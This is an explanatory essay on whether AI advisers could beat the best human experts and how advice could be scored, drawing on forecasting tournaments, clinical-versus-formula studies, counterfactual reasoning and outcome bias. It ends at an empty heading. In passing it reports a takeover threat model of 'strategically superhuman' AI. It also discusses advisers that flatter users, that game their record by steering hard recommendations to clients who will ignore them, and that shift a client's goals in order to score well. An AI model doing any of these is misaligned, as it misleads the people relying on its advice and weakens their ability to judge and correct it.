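# Could AI give better decision advice than the best human experts, and how would we know?

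## What is decision advice, and what would beating the best experts mean?

Decision advice is a recommendation about what to do, together with the options considered, their expected consequences and the reasons for preferring one. Ministers get it from civil servants, companies from consultants, and generals from their staffs. In the last few years, many people have also begun to ask for it from language models, AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Some researchers and company heads expect such systems to advise better than any person can, perhaps soon, while others doubt it. They disagree partly about AI, but also in large part about what "advise" and "better" mean.

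Suppose a strain of bird flu is spreading among poultry and has infected a few farm workers. A manufacturer offers a health minister ten million doses of vaccine for 200 million euros, and she has six weeks to decide whether to buy them. The doses keep for five years. If the strain starts to pass from person to person in that time, the stockpile could save thousands of lives. Otherwise, the ministry will throw the doses away.

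### The five tasks of an adviser

The first task is to frame the problem. The minister has asked about one purchase, but she presumably wants fewer deaths in the next pandemic, whichever virus causes it. A good adviser might point this out and ask whether six weeks is a real deadline or a sales tactic.

The next step is finding options. She could buy half the doses, or only enough for hospital staff. She could pay the manufacturer to keep a production line ready, share a purchase with neighbouring countries, or wait a season for better data on the virus.

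Then the adviser has to predict the results of each option. Suppose the full stockpile would prevent 4,000 deaths if a pandemic came. If the chance of a pandemic within five years is 3%, the purchase saves 120 lives on average, at about 1.7 million euros each. If the chance is 6%, it saves 240, at about 830,000 euros each.

Somebody has to weigh those figures against the minister's goals before they can guide her decision. If her ministry normally spends up to a million euros to save a life, the purchase is worthwhile once the chance of a pandemic passes 5%, so an adviser who believes the chance is 3% will advise against it and one who believes it is 6% will advise in favour. Two advisers who agree on 4% can also disagree about the purchase, if one of them thinks she would find an empty warehouse in a pandemic far worse than a wasted budget. Only she can decide how much worse it would be,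 and the adviser's job is to help her work that out and apply her answer consistently.

Finally, the adviser recommends one course, says how sure they are and checks that it fits the ministry's other plans. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) builds a formal model of this kind of fit, extending earlier work by van den Steen. In the model, a decision's value depends both on whether it is right on its own and on how well it fits the decisions around it, and the two can conflict. For example, the best vaccine on the market may be a poor choice for a country if it needs deep freezing and the country's clinics have only ordinary refrigerators.

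People and machines can split these tasks. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a service for grant makers in which the client supplies the background, the goals and the options (no funding, partial funding, full funding). The system helps word the question and estimates how much each option would change the outcome the applicant wants. If such a system predicted better than any person, it would have beaten the experts at one of the five tasks. Prediction has the best evidence of the five because forecasts can be checked against what happens, while the other four tasks are much harder to score.

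The sources contain little evidence on framing, and it is less favorable to AI. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* describes an exercise in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had to draft forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. The author concluded that the systems had a very long way to go. He writes such questions for a living at a firm that sells human forecasts, and says he is not indifferent to the result.

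Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) compares the advice its author hoped AI would give four invented people with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced. It is an exploratory note from a research group that studies how society might handle very capable AI. In one case, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying but inconclusive test results, while rivals press on. The author wanted the systems to question the choice itself, by asking whether the company could pause for 90 days with set criteria for resuming and whether anyone had asked the rivals about their plans. The author also wanted them to ask who else should be involved in the decision, and whether the belief that the company has a better safety culture might be self-serving. The systems mostly went straight into detailed strategic analysis. They rarely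 challenged the process or mentioned bias, and the author rated them "fairly bad".

Another case resembles the stockpile one. A senator's aide asks which two or three health bills to push, based on their chance of passing and their appeal to voters at home. One of the bills, on pandemic preparedness, scores poorly on both criteria but could matter enormously. The author hoped the systems would answer the question as asked and then raise that bill separately and openly. A couple of them mentioned its importance, but only in passing. A third question was about dividing computing power between teams at an AI company, and the author found the systems too opinionated and too focused on the details of the attached plans. They did acceptably on a fourth, about a change of career.

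This evidence is thin. One person wrote the questions, ideal answers and verdicts over a couple of days, and calls the conclusions very tentative. The comparison also covers only what the systems do unprompted, and a system that accepts a narrow question may be able to widen it when asked. The author admits that an adviser who keeps questioning the question becomes tiresome, and suggests judging a challenge by whether the user would be grateful for it, then or later. Still, a minister who asks whether to buy, and gets ten excellent pages on that question, may never hear about the reserved production line.

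### Better than whom?

"The best human experts" can mean quite different opponents. For the stockpile they would be, from weakest to strongest:

- a typical professional, say the official who handles vaccine contracts and has two days to spare for this one;
- the best individual, the one epidemiologist or forecaster the minister would choose if she could have anybody in the world;
- the best team with weeks to work, in which virologists, economists and a contract lawyer use the whole six weeks, ring the manufacturer and argue with each other;
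- that same team, using AI.

People who claim that AI could beat the best experts tend to mean different experts. Ozzie Gooen (2025), who builds decision-analysis software, mostly has individuals in mind in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*. By an "AI intellectual" he means a system capable of high-level strategic analysis and complex judgements, such as which public companies should dismiss their chief executives or which health measures most people should adopt. He wants its insights to earn respect "comparable to or exceeding that given to the most credible human experts". He also finds it plausible that such systems could become "roughly twice as effective" as top human intellectuals, but he doesn't give a unit for measuring this.

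His main argument is that the writers and forecasters he trusts most rely on public information and careful analysis, without privileged access, and that software should be able to do the same. He adds that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and got their jobs through many other skills, so many powerful people may be fairly easy to outperform at strategy alone. He answers the objection that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, by arguing that AI has also improved at parts of programming that a computer can't check, such as writing simple and maintainable code.

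I think most of this bears on the lower half of the ladder.

Six specialists with six weeks would be much harder for AI to beat than an executive with no time for strategy. Gooen calls the post a collection of thoughts and leaves the hard data for later.

A writer who posts as benwr sets a much higher bar in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which appeared shortly before Gooen's post. benwr argues that humanity would lose control of its future to AI when "strategically superhuman" agents arrive without compatible goals or enforced limits. These agents are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". A commenter objected that if people use AI to plan better, the best groups will improve too, and AI might never overtake them however powerful it became. benwr accepted that the bar would rise, but expected AI systems to be able to adopt many of the same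 improvements. For decision advice, a team using AI is the hardest comparison to beat, and an AI that can't beat it may still be doing most of the team's work.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) what it would take for an AI chief executive to run the company much better than he does, "which clearly will happen someday". When his host pointed to the public side of the job, Altman offered to keep that part and leave the AI with "actually making the good decisions, figuring out what to do". But he also said that OpenAI brings in human experts to understand countries such as Saudi Arabia, and that he didn't expect GPT-6, then unreleased, to replace them.

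Altman's later remarks are mixed. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* that he still wanted to hand the company to an AI eventually. By the summer, according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, he was saying that the world wants a person who answers for a company's decisions. That argument is about responsibility, so it would hold even if an AI could give superb advice. He also said that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with" a certain kind of judgement, which does concern the quality of advice. Altman sells AI, so his confidence and his doubt are both weak evidence.

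The minister needs to compare the AI with whoever would otherwise advise her. A small country may never get the best team in the world, so an AI would be worth having even if it were only better than the country's overworked official. Cost also matters, and Gooen says in a comment under his post that, for the uses he has in mind, the systems could be slow and cost perhaps ten dollars an hour.

### Average decisions, hard decisions and the power to act

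An adviser can beat the experts on most decisions and still leave its client worse off if it does worse on the few that matter most. Suppose the ministry makes 100 decisions, and following an AI's advice instead of the experts' gains it a million euros on each of 95 routine ones but loses it 50 million on each of the five hardest. The ministry ends up 155 million euros worse off. Whether AI has this profile is an open question. Gans presumes that AI does best where data are plentiful and people do best where a situation is new, but he warns that this split lacks foundation and extrapolates from stereotypes about machines and people. The stockpile decision is a new situation, with few precedents and a great deal at stake.

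Advising well also differs from having the power to act. benwr counts persuasion, coalition building and gathering resources over years as parts of strategic skill. In reply to a question from Gooen, benwr said that an agent on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the means to act on that scale. The best adviser could fail to meet this definition because it has no money or staff.

Gans's model puts a number on the gap between good advice and good decisions. Let *a* be the chance that the adviser is right, *m* the chance that the minister's own judgement is right, and *r* the chance that she follows the advice. Her chance of choosing correctly is then

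*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

Suppose a minister is right 60% of the time on her own. An adviser who is right 90% of the time, but whose advice she follows only one time in five, would raise her accuracy to 66%. An adviser who is right 75% of the time, and whose advice she follows four times in five, would raise it to 72%. If the first adviser had formal control over the decisions, 90% of them would be right. These figures assume that the minister is as likely to follow bad advice as good, so she would do better if she could tell the two apart.

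### Why the answer matters

Forethought starts from the idea that AI may speed up technological change so much that people need AI advice just to follow what is happening. Those who rely on it more may then do better and gain outsized influence, so the quality of the advice would affect much more than their own affairs.

Ben Goldhaber goes further in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He thinks good advisers might avert a catastrophic "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates out of control. People would have to trust AI advisers, the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods of finding out what is true, and different advisers and their users would have to be able to trust one another's reasoning. If all this held and the danger were real, he argues, advisers everywhere would warn against it, everyone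 would know that everyone else had heard the same warning, and governments could agree to hold back. Similarly, in the stockpile example, five neighbouring ministers might each refuse a joint purchase because they distrust the others' figures, then agree to it once advisers they all trust arrive at the same estimate.

Goldhaber himself worries that AI advisers might flatter each user's existing beliefs or carry the biases of the companies that build them, and that it might prove too hard to check whether their advice is wise. The last doubt is the most serious, because he explicitly assumes that AI advisers will give good answers.

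Gooen is optimistic about the technology but expects its effects to come slowly. He guesses that a 20% improvement in a company's big-picture strategy might add only 0.5% to its profits. He argues that conventional wisdom is often decent, and that when leaders decide badly, the cause is more often a conflict of interest or stubbornness than a lack of intelligence. Often someone has already recommended the right course and been ignored. If the vaccine factory is in the minister's own constituency, a more accurate estimate of the pandemic risk may not change her decision.

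## How good is the human advice that AI has to beat?

Social scientists have been scoring experts since the 1920s, mostly on their predictions. Experts often score poorly, but some kinds do much better than others.

### Political experts against simple rules

A pundit who says that a war "might" spread is hard to prove wrong. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context, and a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always say that the event almost happened or will still happen. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, had experts give numerical probabilities instead, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

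Tetlock followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions, both inside and outside the experts' own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, gives 28,000 forecasts. The larger number probably counts each rating separately, since every question had three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts divided ten points among the three. For example, they might divide the points between a country's growth falling below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. Tetlock scored the answers both as probabilities and as simple right or wrong guesses.

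The experts did only slightly better than random guessing. The economist John Kay reports that they did worse than simple rules that extrapolate from the past, such as assuming that last year's growth will continue. They also had little advantage over "dilettantes", people who knew about as much as a diligent newspaper reader. Famous experts did worse than obscure ones, and people consulted bad forecasters more often than good ones.

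Some knowledge did help. The dilettantes easily beat undergraduates who had read only a one-page summary, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the book that experts forecast badly but others do worse. The experts answered alone, on subjects where surprises are common, so Tetlock's results are weak evidence of how well six specialists would do with six weeks and a telephone.

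### Clinicians against formulas

Fifty years earlier, the psychologist Paul Meehl had asked a narrower question. Suppose that a psychiatrist and a formula both have the facts about a patient. Which of them combines those facts into a better prediction? Meehl called the first method clinical and the second statistical, and in 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared them. The formula was at least as accurate in every one, as Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recount. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a draw.)

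The formulas could be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which of 3,000 prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a 30-item scale identified 85% of the patients who didn't improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49%. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the staff seem to have noticed useful things but combined them badly.

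Later research mostly supported Meehl. Grove and Meehl describe an analysis of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. "Clearly more accurate" meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians had all the information the formula had, and in most studies more. Their training and experience made almost no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), the full report of the analysis, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Aegisdottir (2006), reviewing 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found a 13% advantage in the most rigorous ones.

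The gap is larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared formulas with experts who knew the jobs and often had extra information about the applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For some measures of academic success, however, the two were practically equal.

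This evidence has limits. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) suggests that doctors and formulas often differ because they use different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. Which is better then depends on whether a missed illness or a false alarm does more harm. Someone also has to choose the question a formula answers and the facts it uses. Parole boards and hiring managers have thousands of past cases to learn from, but a health minister deciding on a vaccine stockpile has only a handful of pandemics.

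### Why inconsistency costs so much

Part of the reason formulas win is that they give the same answer every time. A hiring manager may give great weight to exam results for one candidate and to a firm handshake for the next. Kuncel and colleagues describe this with the "lens model", which separates a judge's weights from the consistency with which the judge applies them. If the judge has no useful insight beyond the formula, and earlier research found that such insight is usually close to zero, then

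judge's accuracy = *f* × *w* × *c*.

Here *f* is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, *w* is how closely the judge's usual weights match the best ones, and *c* is how consistently the judge applies those usual weights. If *f* is 0.44, the figure from the hiring studies, and *w* and *c* are both 0.8, the judge's accuracy is 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.28, which happens to be what the experts achieved. The two values of 0.8 are invented, but they show how two moderate weaknesses can combine to cause a large loss of accuracy.

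They also explain why a formula that uses a judge's usual weights, worked out from past decisions, tends to beat the judge. In the example, *c* rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.35, although the formula adds nothing to what the judge already believed.

Differences between judges do similar damage. Suppose the true chance of a pandemic within five years is 6%, which makes the vaccine purchase worthwhile by the ministry's usual standard. One official estimates 3% and another 9%. They are right on average, but the minister gets opposite advice depending on whom she asks. In general, the average squared error of single judges equals the squared error of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates. Averaging several estimates removes the error due to variance, but not an error that all the judges share.

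### What the best forecasters can do

Tetlock next tried to find out whether people could do better. In 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers started the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The tournament lasted until 2015, and more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). They answered questions like those the agencies put to their own analysts, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

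*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments from the tournament's first two years. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree who received a small fixed sum. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams that could share news and criticise one another's reasoning online.

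After the first year, Mellers and colleagues took the five best forecasters from each of 12 groups. These 60 people, the top 2%, became the "superforecasters" and worked in five teams of 12.

Everyone aimed for a low Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the second-year scores below are half the ones they reported.

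| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and both together by 28%. The superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained individuals. Even in the first week of a question, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in the last week. People chose which questions to answer, which could distort these raw scores, but the ranking was similar when Mellers and colleagues compared forecasters question by question.

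The superforecasters didn't slip back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if their first-year success had been just luck. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with about 1.6 in ordinary teams. It is unclear how much of their success came from talent and how much from working with other good forecasters, because the project left no equally good forecasters in ordinary groups for comparison. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) attributes their success to ability, practice, motivation and the elite teams, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

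Over the tournament's four years, superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters predicting 100 days ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Still, some events surprised everybody. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, slightly worse than untrained individuals and far worse than someone would have scored by saying 50% throughout.

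Superforecasters are the usual opponents in tests of AI forecasting, and they are much stronger than the experts Tetlock studied earlier. But the questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most, while the minister needs a five-year forecast.

### When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. When they examined their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that the signs the expert can see indicate what will happen, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.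 An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition deserves trust, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

The groups that Mellers and colleagues list as well calibrated fit this account. They include weather forecasters predicting rain, expert bridge players and people who bet on horses. When these people say something is 70% likely, it happens about 70% of the time, and they soon learn the outcome.

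Some decisions in business and government give people a fair chance to learn from experience. A supermarket buyer learns within days whether she ordered too much milk, and a hospital manager who staffs a ward every winter sees many similar weeks. Decisions to merge two companies, enter a war or stockpile a vaccine are much harder to learn from. They are rare (a minister may buy a vaccine stockpile only once in her career), each differs from the last, and the results arrive years later, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened.

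An expert's intuition can be reliable for one part of a decision and unreliable for another. An official who has negotiated 200 vaccine contracts may be able to tell at once that the manufacturer's six-week deadline is a bluff, but their feeling about the chance of a pandemic deserves little weight.

Irregular environments are also hard to predict with formulas. Kahneman and Klein thought formulas could still predict better than experts there, because they can detect weak patterns and apply them consistently, but the predictions may remain poor.

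### Advice with a measured effect

All of this evidence concerns predictions and judgements. To find out whether advice helps, someone has to give it to some clients and withhold it from others. Comparing companies that hire consultants with companies that don't isn't enough, because the companies that hire them may have more ambitious owners.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran such a trial in large Indian textile firms and reported it in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They randomly chose some plants to receive free help from an international consulting firm. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers introduce standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. The comparison plants got only the diagnosis. The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that got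 the full help had opened more plants.

The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had not heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. This partly answers Gooen's point that leaders often ignore good advice they already have, since new advice was worth a lot to these mills.

But the trial covered only 17 firms, and the consultants stayed to help carry out their recommendations, so we can't credit the 17% to the advice alone. They were also teaching well-tested methods in factories where managers could count defects every day. The result doesn't show that the same consultants could advise a mill owner well on which country to expand into.

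The bar for AI therefore depends heavily on the field. Simple rules already outperform well-known pundits at forecasting politics and hiring managers at rating applicants, so beating them is a low bar. Teams of superforecasters are much harder to beat on questions that close in three months, as are good consultants in badly run factories. No comparable score seems to exist for the virologists, economists and lawyer who might spend six weeks on the minister's stockpile.

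## Why is advice harder to score than a prediction?

If a forecaster gives a pandemic a 6% chance of starting within five years, anyone can check five years later whether one started. A rival's forecast of the same event can be scored the same way. But if one adviser tells a minister to buy a vaccine and another tells her not to, she can follow only one of them, and nobody sees how the other plan would have turned out.

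### The option nobody took

The statistician Paul Holland called this difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He defined the effect of an action as the difference between what happens if someone takes it and what would have happened if they had done something else. We can observe only one of these results, and the missing one is called the counterfactual. For example, if a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we can't observe how she would have done that year on the standard one.

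The same idea gives a definition of better advice:

value of adviser A over adviser B = expected result of A's option − expected result of B's option.

The expected result of a decision is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a ministry can buy a pandemic stockpile for 200 million euros, the true chance of a pandemic is 6%, and the ministry values each life saved at a million euros. If a pandemic comes, the stockpile saves 4,000 lives, for a net gain of 3.8 billion euros. Otherwise the ministry loses the 200 million. On average, buying gains 40 million euros, so advising the ministry to buy is better by that amount than advising it not to. But there is a 94% chance that no pandemic comes and the adviser who recommended buying seems to have wasted 200 million.

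In this example, the minister can sometimes work out what would have happened if she had chosen differently, since a vaccine against a pandemic that never came would have saved nobody. If a pandemic does come and she has no doses, she can only estimate how many people they would have saved. A government that chooses sanctions over talks has even less evidence, because it never learns how the other side would have negotiated.

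Holland describes two general solutions. The first is to assume that nothing else changed, which is sometimes safe. If a lamp comes on when you flick the switch, you can be fairly sure it would otherwise have stayed off. The assumption is much weaker for wars and pandemics. The second is to compare the average outcome across many cases where the action was taken with the average across many where it wasn't.

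Simply keeping a long record of decisions isn't enough, as Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, shows with an example. It is easiest to follow as a ministry that considers 300 risky projects. Rejecting a project always yields 2, a successful project yields 3 and a failed one yields 1, so a project is worth accepting if its chance of success is above a half. The minister and her adviser both recommend what they honestly think best, but one of them knows more. These are the successes to expect in each case:

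| Minister and adviser | Projects | Successes if the adviser knows more | Successes if the minister knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 100 | 0 (never seen) | 40 (never seen) |
| Adviser accepts, minister rejects | 100 | 80 (never seen) | 40 (never seen) |
| Both accept | 100 | 80 | 80 |

An outsider sees only the last row of successes, which is the same whether the minister wrongly turned down 100 good projects or was right to ignore the advice.

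Babichenko mainly studies cases where both sides know they are being scored, like a government and its opposition before an election. He assumes that they care only about winning the comparison. If they choose at the same time, a simple scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in the long run, but it rewards the decision maker for matching the adviser and the adviser for differing from the decision maker. This can lead to absurd decisions. For example, if everyone knows that one option yields 9 and the other yields 1, the decision maker picks the better one only a tenth of the time. Babichenko proves that with two options, no rule that scores every round in the same way can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the benefit of good decisions, and flipping a coin already guarantees half.

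If one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no such rule works in general, though there is an exception when the adviser speaks first and the choice is between a risky option and one with a known result. More elaborate tests can limit the damage to decisions, for example by using only a few rounds for the comparison. It also helps to ask both sides for forecasts or let them take turns deciding.

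### How many decisions would it take?

Suppose a government randomly assigns its decisions to AI or human advisers, always follows the advice and can tell afterwards whether each decision succeeded. Comparing the two success rates avoids the missing counterfactual, but chance still affects the results. A standard formula gives the number of decisions, *n*, that each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

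*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called 80% power. Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online calculator, uses a version that also allows for groups of different sizes.

The test needs about 1,560 decisions in each group to detect that AI advice raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, but only about 385 to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. (*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 389 for the second case.) Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, because that number varies inversely with the square of the gap.

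A supermarket chain that adjusts thousands of orders a week could collect 3,120 decisions almost at once, while a ministry that makes 100 major decisions a year would need about 31 years.

Advice about rare disasters is even harder to score. When results are measured in euros, the variance of the results replaces the terms in square brackets. With the stockpile figures above, where buying is better by 40 million euros on average, the formula gives about 4,400 such decisions in each group. In practice more would be needed, because the formula assumes that cases are independent, and a pandemic hits many countries at once.

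This is much less of a problem for forecasts. The tournament described earlier could rank thousands of people because they answered the same questions, and everyone who answered a question got a score for it.

### Only disagreements separate two advisers

If an AI and a panel of experts recommend the same option, the result says nothing about which of them is better. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 two-way choices, and the AI is right in 60% of the other 20. That makes 12 wins for the AI and 8 for the experts, so the AI's overall lead is four percentage points:

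20% × (60% − 40%) = 4%.

The AI's lead is the same no matter how many of the 80 shared recommendations were right. If 60 of them were, the AI would be right in 72% of all choices and the experts in 68%. To detect that difference by comparing overall success rates, the government would need about 2,050 decisions in each group.

A better test would record both recommendations for every decision and flip a coin to choose between them only when they differ. It would then compare success rates of 60% and 40%, which requires about 95 disagreements in each group, or about 950 decisions in total. At 100 major decisions a year, this would still take more than nine years.

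An AI that almost always agrees with the experts can't be much better than they are, though it may look impressive. One that often disagrees with them could be much better or much worse. It is also easier to test, provided the government is willing to follow its advice in about half of the cases where the experts object.

### Late results and half-followed advice

All these calculations assume that results arrive promptly and that the client follows the adviser's recommendation. Neither is likely for the largest decisions. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that the consequences of a diplomatic decision can unfold over months or years, involve people nobody had considered, and be impossible to trace to a single choice. AI companies also update their models, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. If the minister buys the vaccine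 on an AI's advice this year, she may not learn whether the advice was good until 2031, when that version is no longer in use.

Clients also pick the advice they like. Suppose an AI gives the minister 60 recommendations that please her party and 40 that would annoy it. She follows only the welcome ones, and 70% of them succeed, so the AI's visible success rate is 70%. Its true rate across all 100 recommendations is 78% if 90% of the others would have succeeded, but 46% if only 10% would have. An adviser who wants a good record can save difficult recommendations for clients who are sure to ignore them.

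More often, people mix advice with their own opinion and with what they hear elsewhere. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made numerical forecasts with help from a personal AI and a company's AI. In some rounds, the company's AI deliberately erred by exactly as much as the personal AI but in the opposite direction, so averaging the two would have given the right answer. Participants didn't quite do that, but their average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the company's AI made no such adjustment. Scoring each recommendation separately would have marked the adjusted ones as wrong, although they led to better forecasts.

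The opposite can happen too. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that informative advice can make a rational person's decisions worse, because she then gathers less information herself. For example, suppose the minister would be right 60% of the time on a guess and 85% after three weeks of inquiries. An AI that is right 80% of the time gives her an answer at once. Making the inquiries as well would raise her accuracy to 90%, but she decides that ten more points aren't worth three weeks. Her accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. She may still be better off, since she has three weeks for other work. A fair test would have to record that she skipped the inquiries, as well as what she decided.

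Advice can also change what other people do. An AI might correctly tell one minister that the manufacturer's deadline is a bluff and that she should wait for a lower price. If 30 ministers follow the same advice, the manufacturer may sell its doses elsewhere or shut the production line. A trial with a single ministry wouldn't reveal this problem. In foreign policy, rivals may study the AI adviser. Pozniak and Sania warn that rivals could exploit its weaknesses, and that allies who rely on similar models could all make the same mistake.

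### Good decisions with bad endings

Even when the outcome of a decision is known, people tend to give it too much weight in judging the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The doctor knew the same things in both versions of the case, but the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

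The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description included, so in a later experiment Baron and Hershey used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In other versions he took the $200, and participants rated his choice at 15.1 when they learned the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned it would have won. Revealing the result of the gamble he declined therefore gave them another outcome to judge him by that depended on luck.

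Telling people to ignore the result may not help much. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured the decisions that had turned out well. The study was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people and found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Lewis and Simmons (2020) call the bias pervasive.

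Outcomes are still some evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey say it is reasonable to judge by results when little is known about what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. They add that a run of similar decisions can teach people the real odds. Judging by results goes wrong when the odds are already known or when there is only one case, as for a minister who wants to know whether her stockpile advice was good.

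Clients who judge advisers by results may drop the good ones. If the chance of a pandemic really is 6%, a minister who judges by results will usually conclude that the adviser who told her to buy was wrong.

### When people want different things

Advice is also harder to score because advisers can disagree about what counts as success. Suppose two advisers agree on every fact about the vaccine, including a 4% chance of a pandemic. The purchase would save 160 lives on average, at 1.25 million euros each. One adviser thinks the ministry should pay up to a million euros to save a life and recommends against it. The other would pay up to a million and a half and recommends it. Neither a pandemic nor five years without one would show which adviser was right. Even a complete record of both possible futures wouldn't settle it, because they disagree about how much public money should be spent to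 save a life.

Governments usually have several goals at once. Pozniak and Sania list security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home, and conclude that "defining success is therefore partly a political act". They would give credit to systems that lay out the trade-offs instead of forcing a single answer. Babichenko finds a similar limit in his mathematical model, which no longer has a best decision if groups value results differently. It leaves only the options that can't be improved for one group without harming another, and there may be many of those.

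*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluations report whose objective they use. It adds that an AI can influence which outcomes count as success. An adviser that talks about budgets for a year may make the ministry care more about saving money, and then score well by helping to save it. Human advisers do this too, and sometimes they should, since part of their job is to help clients work out what they want. But a score based on the client's satisfaction at the end doesn't show whether the adviser met her original goals or changed them to fit the advice.

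### Don't human advisers have the same problem?

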